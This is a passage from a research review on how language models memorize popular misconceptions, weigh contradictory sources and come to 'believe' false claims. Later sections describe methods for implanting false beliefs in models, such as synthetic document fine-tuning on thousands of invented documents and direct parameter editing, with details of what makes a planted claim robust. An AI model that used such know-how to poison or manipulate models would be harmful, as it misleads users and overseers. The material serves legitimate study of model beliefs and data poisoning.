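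*Memory Dial* (2026), which describes a training method with an adjustable pressure to memorize, contains a similar contrast. At zero pressure, the loss on the endings of frequent sequences was 32.40, compared with 36.76 for rare ones. Raising the pressure reduced the loss by 5.19 for frequent sequences and by 7.07 for rare ones, but the loss on rare ones remained higher throughout. Which kind appears easier to memorize therefore depends on whether we compare the final level of recall or the improvement. Similarly, Morris and colleagues, whose measure subtracts what general patterns could predict, found that the most memorized documents contained rare words.

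Researchers can use an artificial grammar to measure generalization and memorization separately, in bits. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses strings of six tokens from a vocabulary of 60. Guessing every token at random takes 35.44 bits per string. A model that had learned the grammar perfectly, but had no information about which strings were in its training text, would need 20.93 bits. Any reduction below 20.93 bits has to come from information about particular strings.

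No one knows the equivalent of 20.93 bits for an English sentence, so researchers have to estimate it by training a second model without the sentence. For a popular saying, the estimate depends on how many copies they remove. If 10,000 pages contain the saying about lightning, removing one would hardly change its surprisal, and the counterfactual score would be close to zero. Removing all 10,000 would raise the surprisal from 3 bits to 40 in the example above. The second comparison is the relevant one because the rebuttal is about what a model gains by storing a misconception at all.

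### Simple text and familiar text

Some text, like a table of zeros or a list of consecutive numbers, is simple enough that a model can predict it without having stored it. Other text, such as the sayings about lightning and broken mirrors, becomes predictable only after a model has stored it.

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) made this distinction in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, which studied 64-token sequences that Pythia models had memorized. They classed a sequence as reconstruction if it followed a repeating or counting pattern, as recitation if it had at least six copies in the training text, and as recollection otherwise. Recitation accounted for most of the memorized text, including religious texts and software licenses. As models grew from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, recollection rose from 4.5% to 11.3% of the total, while reconstruction barely increased, presumably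 because even the smallest models could already continue simple patterns.

Rare sequences that a model had memorized had clearly lower perplexity than rare sequences it hadn't, but this difference almost disappeared for heavily repeated sequences. Popular misconceptions are heavily repeated, so whether they are otherwise easy to predict may matter less for memorization than the results for rare sequences suggest.

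An unpredictable prompt may even help memorization. After controlling for other factors, Prashanth and colleagues found that unpredictable prompts were associated with memorization, except in cases of reconstruction. They suggest that an unusual prompt often precedes only one continuation, so it can serve as a unique index to the stored text. This resembles the explanation for the random letters. However, another analysis in the same paper linked recitation to predictable prompts.

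The uncertainty of the continuation therefore matters most for the rebuttal. In *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that the best strategy for reproducing text after a given prompt is to choose the prompt's most common continuation, which succeeds as often as that continuation occurs. In the lightning example, a model could correctly complete 80% of the sentences that begin with "Lightning never strikes", but only 1% of those that begin with "Last night, lightning struck".

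Li and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on 9,723 medical questions and answers. The model tended to recall longer stretches of text when the opening resembled other openings in the data. This is only indirect support, because the researchers didn't vary how many different continuations followed the same opening.

The rebuttal requires a misconception to have a recognizable opening that most writers finish in the same way, and to be repeated often enough for a model to learn the connection. The saying about lightning fits this description well, but the belief that sugar makes children hyperactive fits it poorly because people word it in so many ways. The rebuttal doesn't require misconceptions to be simple in themselves, so a result about tables or compressed file sizes is weak evidence for or against it.

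## Does a shared falsehood compete better with the truth than scattered errors do?

Many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Suppose 30% of the texts that name a capital for Australia give the right answer, Canberra, and 70% give some other city. If the wrong texts divide evenly among ten cities, including Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, each wrong answer appears in only 7% of the texts, and Canberra is the most common answer. But if all the wrong texts give Sydney, then Sydney is the most common answer, at 70%.

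Both cases contain the same amount of truth and error, and differ only in how concentrated the errors are. Storing ten wrong answers takes more room than storing one, but even if storage took no room, Canberra would beat the scattered errors and lose to the shared one, because the result depends only on each answer's share of the total. A shared falsehood can therefore beat the truth for a reason unrelated to how few bits it takes to store.

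### From proportions to an answer

A model that reproduced the proportions in its training text would give Canberra a probability of 30% in both cases. Whether it matters that the errors are concentrated on one wrong answer then depends on how a program picks an answer from the model's probabilities. If it picks at random according to those probabilities, it outputs Canberra 30% of the time in both cases. If it always picks the most likely answer, it always outputs Canberra in the first case and never in the second.

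A setting called temperature covers the range between these two methods. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Temperature | Chance of "Canberra" against ten scattered errors | Chance of "Canberra" against one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 3% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

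*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that answering at a low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the people who produced the training data. It also proved that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't do better than its best source, provided that every source is equally likely to have answered each question. The researchers tested this by training networks on records of chess games. At a temperature of 0.001, networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached a rating of around 1500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so a majority vote tends to exclude their blunders. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers connect this with a lack of diversity in its data.

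Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested a similar kind of voting on facts. They simulated 100 sources that each got only 20% of a set of invented facts right and made independent errors about the rest. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by all the sources. The model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single source.

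### The same error rate, scattered and shared

Image classifiers are networks that learn from labeled examples to name what a picture shows. They provide a direct test of whether errors do more harm when they are concentrated on one wrong answer. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labeled examples for every correctly labeled picture of a handwritten digit. About 11 of every 101 labels were then correct, and each of the nine wrong digits had about 10. A network trained on these labels still classified over 90% of new pictures correctly. In another experiment, the researchers made some wrong labels more common than others. The networks still performed well as long as the correct label remained the most common by at least a small margin.

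*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) compared scattered and shared labeling errors at the same rate in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures in ten classes. In the scattered version, each mislabeled picture got a random wrong label, while in the shared version, all the mislabeled pictures of one class got the same wrong label. For example, every mislabeled cat was labeled a deer.

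| Share of wrong labels | Accuracy with scattered errors | Accuracy with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% |

Sharing an error made a large difference only when the error was about as common as the truth. When a third of the labels were wrong, the truth was twice as common as the shared error, and the shared error did little more damage than scattered ones. When half were wrong, the truth and the shared error were equally common, but the truth was still nine times as common as any one scattered error, and the shared error did much more damage. A dataset with 100 classes showed a similar contrast when half the labels were wrong, with accuracies of 61.7% for scattered errors and 33.4% for shared ones.

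*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) found that classifiers resist wrong labels that are spread randomly but not ones concentrated in one region of the data. One of its classifiers, K-NN, labels each example by a vote among the most similar training examples. By the same reasoning, a collection of text could have a low average error rate and still produce false answers on the few subjects where most writers share a mistake.

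Peng and Jin also trained a small GPT-2 on web text while replacing half of the tokens it had to predict with random ones. Its average surprisal on clean text rose from about 4.1 to 5.2 bits per token. A model that copied the proportions of correct and random tokens would give each correct token half the probability it otherwise would, which would raise surprisal by 1 bit. The model's most likely token could still be the right one nearly every time, since the random tokens were spread over a vocabulary of about 50,000.

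### Contradictory mathematics

The truth can win a vote against scattered errors without any special advantage. A defender of the original argument would also expect training on contradictory text to raise the truth's probability above its share of the text. Krestnikov tested this by training small networks from scratch on mathematics problems.

The main collection contained 5,000 problems, each with one correct solution and one incorrect one. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In the random-error version, the incorrect solution contained a plausible slip that led to an answer such as 2x + 11. In the coherent version, the incorrect solutions to each type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Nothing in the text marked which solutions were correct. The networks had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters.

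Pair accuracy measures how often a network gives a correct solution a higher probability than an incorrect one. Krestnikov's largest networks scored 87.4% after training with random errors. But this score is misleading for the same reason that Canberra won the vote. Suppose a problem has ten possible slips and a network copies the proportions in its training text exactly, giving the correct solution a probability of 50% and each slip 5%. The correct solution wins every comparison with a single slip, although the network has no tendency to favor the truth.

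Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all the incorrect ones together. For a correct solution c and the k incorrect solutions that the error-making program could have produced, f₁ to fₖ, the score is

share = P(c) / (P(c) + P(f₁) + … + P(fₖ))

For the network that copies the proportions, this share is 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. The result would be the same with two possible slips or a hundred, so 50% is the neutral score whenever half the solutions in the training text are correct. A higher share means the network has moved probability from the errors to the truth.

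| 86-million-parameter networks | Random errors | Coherent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of probability on the correct solution | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| Neutral share | 50% | 50% |

With random errors, the networks gave the truth a share of the probability nine percentage points above its proportion of the text, though its advantage appeared to be 37 points when measured by pair accuracy. In a second collection, where each problem appeared with either a correct or an incorrect solution, the truth's share was 59.4%. So the networks did favor the truth, but most of its apparent advantage came from the errors splitting the remaining probability.

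The coherent false rule did no worse than the truth. Its result was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and each extra token lowers a string's probability. When the solutions were the same length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3% across the four network sizes.

The advantage over random errors was harder to find in smaller networks. In the main collection, the share was 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters, 31.6% at 12 million and 44.1% at 26 million. Small networks were so uncertain about the mathematics that they spread probability over wrong answers they had never been trained on, so these low figures don't show that they favored errors. When Krestnikov trained networks on correct solutions alone, which should have produced a share of 100%, the smallest scored 64%. In the second collection, the tendency toward the truth appeared at 12 million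 parameters and above.

The correct solution kept an advantage even when random errors outnumbered it. With four incorrect solutions for every correct one, the neutral share is 20%, and the largest networks gave the correct solution 36.1%. With two incorrect solutions for every correct one, they gave the correct solution 44.9%, against a neutral share of 33.3%.

In another test, the networks wrote out solutions to 500 problems by choosing the most likely token at each step. The largest networks trained with random errors solved 52.8%, and those trained with the false rule solved 35.5%. A gap of about 15 percentage points also appeared at 12 million parameters, where the share had shown no tendency toward the truth. Networks trained with random errors could therefore give more correct answers without giving the truth more than its proportional share, as in the vote about Canberra.

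### What Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper reported that pair accuracy rose from about 65% in the smallest networks to 85% in the largest, and other pages still repeat similar figures as a measure of how strongly training favors the truth. That version also claimed that the preference for correct answers grows as the false system becomes harder to compress. Krestnikov has since withdrawn that claim because two experiments designed to support it failed once all possible errors were counted.

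One experiment assigned each problem a false rule at random from a set of up to ten. With ten rules, an ideal coder would need about 3.3 extra bits per incorrect solution to record which rule it followed, so the correct solution's share of the total should have risen as rules were added. Pair accuracy did rise, from 79.1% with two rules to 90.1% with ten, but the correct solution's share fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. Networks of the size tested, 3.5 million parameters, tend to score too low on this share, but there was no sign of the predicted rise.

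The other experiment made a single false rule longer by drawing its errors from a larger table of stored constants, with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. If networks favor short descriptions, the truth should do better as the table grows. The results for the largest networks were as follows.

| Constants in the false rule | Correct solution against the one error the text used | Correct solution against all possible errors |
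|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 51.9% |
| 16 | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| 64 | 71.8% | 51.3% |

The total probability of all the errors hardly changed as the table grew, except that the correct solution's share dropped after the first row. The middle column appears to confirm the prediction because it counts only one error, whose share kept shrinking. The networks became less able to learn the table as it grew, so they couldn't predict which error a new problem would have and divided the false half of the probability among many candidates.

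A comparison using gzip, an ordinary file compressor, had the same problem. Across nine sets of problems, pair accuracy tended to be higher when gzip compressed the incorrect solutions less well than the correct ones. But four of the nine sets were mixtures of false rules, and adding rules both makes text harder to compress and splits the probability among more errors. When Krestnikov used the share for the experiments with one or more false rules, the association was reversed, though with only five data points this could be chance.

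After the correction, these experiments support neither the defenders' claim that falsehoods lose to the truth in proportion to the length of their description, nor the critics' claim that popular falsehoods survive because their descriptions are short.

The first row of the table also contains an exception, a false rule with one constant. This rule is about as simple and consistent as a rule can be, yet the correct solution's share was above 50% at every size, from 62.6% in the smallest networks to 55.6% in the largest. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the result but notes that this rule left the rest of the derivation correct. That may matter, because the other false rules applied throughout.

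Another result suggests that a consistent falsehood can compete less well with the truth when the text contradicts its consequences. When Krestnikov added checks that connected an answer to other parts of mathematics, the networks' pair accuracy against coherent errors rose from 47.2% to 70.9% at the smallest size and from 51.4% to 60.5% at the largest. But Krestnikov didn't calculate the share for this experiment, so part of the increase could have another cause.

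### When a model can predict which error comes next

Krestnikov's experiments began from the formula given earlier for an ideal learner that records answers from a correct system and a false one. The learner stores each system once, but it also has to record which system each answer came from. This list, L(z), gets longer with every text unless the text itself reveals its source.

In the Canberra example, 30% of the texts are true, so it takes 1.74 bits to identify a text as true and 0.51 bits to identify one as false. If all the false texts say Sydney, they need no further bits. If they are split evenly among ten cities, recording which city each one names takes another 3.32 bits, for a total of 3.84. The truth therefore takes fewer bits than any scattered error but more than the shared one. Over a million texts, the learner needs about 3.2 million bits for the answers if the errors are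 scattered and about 0.9 million if they are shared. Almost none of this difference would come from storing the nine extra city names.

This suggests that the length of the false rule matters less than whether a model can predict its output. Krestnikov tested that idea with a new set of multiplication errors. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and the experiments differed in how one was chosen for the training text. In one version, the choice was random. In another, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which offset from a table of ten was added to the correct answer. If the digit 3 corresponds to an offset of 4, for example, then 12 × 13, which is 156, always appears with the wrong answer 160. A network could learn this table and predict the error in a problem that wasn't in its training text.

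The correct answer's share of the probability, for networks of different sizes, was as follows.

| How the text chose its errors | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By one coherent rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By the last digit of one number | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

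The range of possible answers in the score was the same in the first and last rows. The truth scored about 5 points above the neutral 50% when the errors were unpredictable and about 7 below it when a digit revealed them. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which was harder to learn, the truth scored around 49%. A fixed rule that a network can't learn has the same effect as chance. When the choice depended on all the numbers in a way that no network managed to learn, the truth scored 54.8% at 474 million parameters, about the same as with random errors.

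The correct answer was still more likely than the particular error that the digit picked out. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer received 43.4% of the total probability and 65.1% of the probability that the two shared, so the network gave very roughly a quarter of the total to the predictable error and a third to all the other wrong answers. These networks had learned the table only in part. A network that had fully learned it would have divided its probability evenly between the correct answer and the predictable error, with almost nothing left for the others.

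Krestnikov leaves open whether the networks shifted toward the false system or were just less sure of the correct multiplication. Nobody can check, because the saved results contain only ratios of probabilities and the networks no longer exist. The two sets of training text also used different problems, so one may have taught multiplication better than the other. A learnable table is both easier to predict and takes less space to store, so the experiment can't separate those two properties either.

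Scattered errors lost ground to the truth, while a coherent false rule did not. This is the most reliable part of the result for understanding popular misconceptions, but it has limits. The larger networks completed less than half of one pass through their training text, and most results above 474 million parameters come from two runs. A network of 413 million parameters with an older design showed almost no advantage for the truth over random errors.

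### How much frequency matters

When a single false rule competes with the truth, a network usually favors whichever is more common. Using the smallest networks, Krestnikov varied the proportion of solutions that followed the false rule and counted the pairs in which the network gave the false solution the higher probability.

| Correct solutions in the text | Solutions that follow the false rule | Pairs in which the false solution was more likely |
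|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 53% |
| 40% | 60% | 72% |
| 30% | 70% | 85% |
| 20% | 80% | 90% |

Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one possible error, so the probability of an error is not divided among several false solutions. A network that copied a 40/60 division exactly would make the false solution more likely in every pair, so the percentages don't show that the networks exaggerated the majority's view. These networks favored the false solution in fewer pairs than that, perhaps because they were too small to learn either system well.

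The result means that a misconception has a serious advantage over its correction wherever the misconception is more common. It also limits the rebuttal, because when most texts about a subject are right, a shared falsehood is at a disadvantage that storing it in only a few bits doesn't overcome.

Krestnikov tried to extend the experiments to ordinary writing by changing names, dates and numbers in Wikipedia paragraphs. The replacements were random in one version and consistent across the whole collection in the other, where one city, for example, always replaced the same other city. With consistent replacements, the networks gave the true paragraph the higher probability in only 45.9–48.7% of pairs, so they didn't filter out the falsehoods.

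With random replacements, the figure was 69.5–71.5%, but we can learn very little from it. A typical paragraph had eight replaced items, each with many possible substitutes, so no single false paragraph could receive much probability. A network that only copied the proportions would score close to 100%. Krestnikov also tested paragraphs with only one item to replace, where all the substitutes could be listed. There were about 2,800 on average, and even a network trained only on true paragraphs gave the correct item just 5.6% of the total probability. The share is therefore not a useful measure for those paragraphs, and whether networks discount scattered errors in ordinary prose remains unknown.

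### Which texts count for more

People who know a subject often write about it more than people who don't. Suppose that only 30% of people know that Canberra is Australia's capital, but that they mention it four times as often as the others mention Sydney. Canberra then appears in 120 texts for every 70 with Sydney, or 63% of the total, even though most people are wrong.

Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. They divided their invented facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each simulated source its own areas of knowledge. A source that was right about a proportion s of the facts in a subject wrote about each of those facts with probability

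αs + (1 − α)

where α measures how closely the source keeps to what it knows. If α is 0, it writes about everything equally. If α is 1, a source that is right about a tenth of a subject mentions only a tenth of the facts in it. With many sources and a high α, the model's accuracy was close to perfect, even though each source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The experiment seems to have used random errors, as the earlier one did, so it shows the benefit of expert sources more clearly than it shows a victory over a shared misconception.

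A model might also learn to give some texts more weight than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five texts in one style gave one set of details, and five in another style gave different details. They then tested which details the model assigned a higher probability.

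| Styles in conflict | Cases in which the first style's details were more likely |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |

The neutral score is again 50%, because the two versions were equally frequent. The model favored newspapers over novels about as strongly when the test sentences sounded like a novel, so it wasn't just matching their style. Among the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

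This could help the truth if careful writers are less likely to repeat a misconception. But Li and colleagues found that the preference depended on agreement with other texts. They put the names of invented newspapers in front of some biographies and made one group of newspapers agree with most other texts about certain people. For other people, covered by only one newspaper from each group, the model then tended to favor the group that had agreed with the majority. When both groups had equal support, it favored neither.

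The model's initial preference for newspapers also disappeared when neutral texts supported newspapers and novels equally. When nine out of ten neutral texts supported the novels, the model favored novels instead. The model had therefore favored a formal style because texts written in it had usually agreed with other texts.

This mechanism should work against scattered errors. A source that makes a different mistake each time will rarely agree with other sources, so a model can learn to discount it. A shared falsehood is harder to discount, because the texts that repeat it agree with one another. If those texts are the majority, a source that repeats the falsehood may even look more reliable, and a source that corrects it may look less reliable. The experiments fine-tuned models on text about invented people, so we don't know how strong this effect is when a model learns from the whole web.

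Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that a model can carry such a judgment over to new statements. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on statements linking the aliases to the people, along with questions and answers about the aliases. One random string marked statements that fitted the answers, and another marked statements that didn't. They then trained the model on new marked statements without any questions. The model later made more use of the statements marked with the first string, although nothing in the second round of training rewarded this.

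The differences were small, and in one test the model oddly did better with a marker it had never encountered than with the reliable one. "Reliable" here means only that a marker helped to predict other training text, and a site that repeats a popular misconception can help to predict a great deal of such text.

Models also have to weigh sources when a prompt contains contradictory documents. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) set tables from a government registry against tables from social media users, and in some cases included the same user's table twice. The repetition influenced the models' answers even though it added no independent source. Instructing the models to consider credibility and repetition reduced this bias but didn't restore their usual ranking of the sources. Repetition in a prompt works differently from repetition in training, but in both cases a model may treat copies as independent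 sources.

### Two answers in one network

The ideal learner in Krestnikov's formula keeps both systems, and some evidence suggests that real networks also store competing facts side by side. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 two biographies of each of 1,000 invented people. The two biographies differed on only one point, such as the person's university. A second copy of the model got only one biography of each person.

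A network of this kind processes text in layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would give if it stopped at a particular layer. Both copies grew steadily more certain through the middle layers. From layer 40 of 48 onward, the copy with one biography continued toward near certainty, while the other became less certain as probability moved to competing answers. Pham and colleagues found the same pattern in three other models, but no single mechanism that settles such conflicts. They suggest that separate circuits may hold the competing facts.

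They then tried to change the answer by copying the activity of one attention layer from the model without the contradiction into the model with it. Attention layers combine information from different words. Copying the best layer switched the answer to the other biography in 21–67% of cases, depending on the model. For real-world facts that change over time or that people dispute, the best results were only 14–43%. Competing claims in ordinary text may therefore be less neatly separated than claims about two invented universities.

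## Does a model that stores a falsehood also believe it?

A network that has stored a claim can repeat it without relying on it. Similarly, many aquarium owners can recite the saying that a goldfish has a three-second memory but don't rely on it. Their own fish have learned when to expect food and gather at the glass before every meal.

We can't settle whether a language model is like these owners by asking for its sincere opinion, so researchers test what it does. In this section, a model believes a claim to the extent that it

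- gives the claim in answer to questions worded in many different ways,
- reasons from the claim, for instance by telling a child that a goldfish can't learn a trick, and
- keeps the claim when someone challenges it.

This definition leaves open whether a model has convictions in any richer sense. A model can pass one of the tests and fail another.

### Wording that is cheap and wording that is useful

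The rebuttal relies heavily on fixed wording, which made the ten-percent saying far easier to encode than a loosely worded claim. But a model could store a fixed saying as an isolated string, predicting "three-second memory" after "a goldfish has a" without connecting the phrase to anything else about fish.

A model might use the claim about goldfish's memory more widely if it is trained on loosely worded remarks that link goldfish to forgetting in several contexts. For example, one writer jokes that a forgetful uncle is "a complete goldfish", and another says a small bowl is fine because every lap looks new. But the model then has many more words to encode. This is a problem for the rebuttal, because the wording that makes a falsehood easiest to encode may also be the least likely to turn it into a belief.

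Most of the extra bits record how each writer phrased the remark, and a true claim in loose wording needs them too. The capacity experiments suggested that a stored claim need not take up more room when its wording varies. But a low code length for a string is weak evidence of whether the model believes the claim in it.

### Reciting a fact and answering questions about it

In 2023, before their work on capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li showed that a network can memorize a text and still be unable to answer questions about it. They gave each of 100,000 invented people a six-sentence biography that always listed the details in the same order, from birth date to place of work. After training on the biographies, the networks correctly predicted the first token of each detail more than 99% of the time. The researchers then trained the networks on questions about half of the people, such as "What is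 the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half.

The networks answered 9.7% of the new questions correctly. Larger networks and longer training didn't solve the problem, even when a network with 682 million parameters trained on each biography 1,350 times.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each detail from a network's internal activity at successive points in a biography. The classifiers could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before its name. The network had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding details together, roughly as "born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT, so works at Meta". A question that gives only the person's name doesn't supply those details.

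More varied training text removed most of the problem.

| Training text for each person | Correct answers to new questions |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, in the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

When the network had been trained on the most varied text, a classifier could recover nearly every detail about a person from the network's activity as soon as the person's name had appeared.

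The networks in the third row never saw a sentence reworded, but changing the text before each sentence was enough to raise their accuracy to 70%. A popular saying that turns up in a pet-care guide, a comedy sketch and an article about smartphones also follows different text each time, even if its own wording never changes. The saying also names its subject right before the claim. In the biographies, only the birth date came right after the person's name, and even networks trained on one biography per person answered 33% of the questions about it correctly.

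Two further experiments suggest that other text can make a fixed saying usable. In the first, Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five varied biographies each. They trained the networks only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the people with unvaried biographies rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. In the second, they mixed questions about half of the people into the training text from the start. Accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with only one biography per person.

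Web text contains many questions with answers and many facts in several wordings, so a large model probably gets both kinds of help. But the helpful text had to be similar in form. When the researchers replaced the celebrities with text from Wikipedia and books, the networks still did poorly on questions about the other people. For the goldfish saying, similar text might include other short claims about animals, such as that ostriches bury their heads in the sand.

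In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used more realistic text to separate memory for wording from memory for facts. They had GPT-4o invent events, write a structured fact sheet about each, and turn each fact sheet into news articles, blog posts, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries and corporate documents. They then trained existing Llama and Gemma models on a mix of 5% invented text and 95% ordinary web text. They tested memory for facts with multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without the documents.

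Training on the fact sheets improved the multiple-choice answers less than training on the articles or posts did, even though the fact sheets state the facts most directly and in the fewest words. Despite this small improvement, the models memorized the fact sheets fastest, with a training loss that soon approached zero.

This fits the idea that the text that is easiest to store is not the most useful, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The training text included only about 66 fact sheets, so training repeated them many more times than the articles. Also, when Kirchenbauer and colleagues left some events out of training, the models still improved on questions about those events, though slightly less. Part of the improvement must have come from something other than the particular facts, such as learning the kind of answer GPT-4o tends to invent.

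### How deeply a model can absorb a falsehood

Answering a question is only the first of the three tests. The other two, reasoning from a claim and keeping it under challenge, correspond to what Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) call generality and robustness in *Believe It or Not*. They measured both as parts of "belief depth", along with a third part, whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements.

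They chose 24 false claims that differed in plausibility. Some were about recent events, such as a golfer's supposed refusal to join a rival tour. Others were technical errors that sound reasonable, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The "egregious" ones, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law, contradicted basic knowledge.

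Slocum and colleagues tried to implant each claim in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, in three ways.

1. They gave the model a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written.
2. They edited the model's parameters directly, with a method that makes a chosen subject lead to a different answer.
3. They trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents set in a world where the claim is true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. This is called synthetic document fine-tuning.

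One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. To test whether models would apply the claim in other tasks, the researchers asked them for smart oven software, safety advice for bakery kitchens, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models that had the claim in their prompt or had been trained on the documents used it in such tasks, but directly edited models mostly did not.

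Slocum and colleagues tested whether prompted models and models trained on documents would keep a false claim when it was challenged. They told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning didn't make them drop it either. A Qwen model trained on the cake documents mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice, compared the two temperatures and still chose 450°F.

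In another comparison, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how different they were. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. The paraphrases worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much worse when a task required the model to reason from it. So even many different wordings of a claim may not be enough for a model to reason from it. Documents that put the claim to different uses worked better.

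Most writers who repeat the saying that goldfish have a three-second memory are making a joke or listing animal facts, and few work out what it would mean for breeding, feeding or veterinary care. A model trained on such text may repeat the claim when asked about goldfish memory but ignore it when asked how to train a goldfish.

### Why some false claims stayed brittle

The documents usually worked, and the main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called the law false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticize a text that stated it.

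The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before this training. That probability accounted for around 60% of the variation between claims on most of the tests. Using more documents, and more varied ones, helped the implausible claims more than the plausible ones. With the amount of training held constant, replacing 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones lowered belief in one egregious claim from 80% to 50%, while belief in the more plausible claims hardly fell.

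Implausible claims are probably brittle because the model has stored so much else that conflicts with them, though these results don't establish this. The law of gravity affects the length of the year, the tides and the paths of satellites. The invented documents can cover only some of these subjects, and what the model has learned about the rest still supports the true law. In the earlier comparison of code lengths, the model that treated the falsehood as fact had the same problem, because every passage that depended on the truth added to its total code length.

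Popular misconceptions usually sound plausible, more like the claim about concrete than the one about gravity, so they might become deeply embedded. But in the experiments, the model read the invented documents after its original training, and those documents never contradicted the claim. In ordinary training, a model reads the goldfish saying mixed with corrections of it and reports of trained goldfish. The experiments show how deeply a falsehood can be embedded when nearly everything favors it.

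The internal measurements also separated plausible claims from implausible ones, though less clearly. Classifiers that could tell true from false statements about general knowledge classified most of the implanted claims as true. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model and searched for any consistent difference between the false claims and true statements. They found one for most of the false claims, but not for any of those about events after the model's original training or for three of the five about earlier events. Such a difference doesn't necessarily mean disbelief, because the invented documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

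### Steady answers that give way

A model can give the same answer every time and still hold it weakly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found that even perfectly consistent answers could quickly collapse when the prompt included mildly interfering material. They proposed a measure called neighbor-consistency belief, which checks whether a model's answers to related questions fit together. Answers about facts that scored high on it held up better under interference. Training designed to make answers stable across contexts reduced the brittleness of rarely mentioned knowledge by about 30%.

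For the goldfish saying, the related questions might be whether a goldfish can learn a maze, recognize its owner or remember where it found food last week. A model that says "three seconds" every time but answers yes to all of these would score poorly, and we'd expect it to drop the saying easily. But Xu and colleagues found brittleness even in facts that models answered correctly, so a model that abandons a claim under pressure hasn't necessarily stored it as false.

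A model can also act on a claim while treating it as someone else's. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) gave Qwen3-8B false facts in its prompt. The model often acted on them but almost always mentioned that they came from the prompt. The researchers count a response as belief only if the model acts on the fact and presents it as its own knowledge. By that standard, the original model believed 9% of the facts on simple questions.

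They then trained the model on invented documents about many different false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. Afterwards, they filled the tag with facts that had never appeared in training. The belief rate on these new facts was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The models were still worse at maintaining a fact when challenged than models trained on thousands of documents about that fact alone.

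Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of doubt inside the models. They translated activity in the middle layers into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up. In the original model, these words appeared often when the prompt contained a false fact. A model trained on documents about one false fact showed little sign of doubt about that fact but still showed signs of doubt about other false facts. However, the training also made such models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist.

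### Storing a claim as something that certain people say

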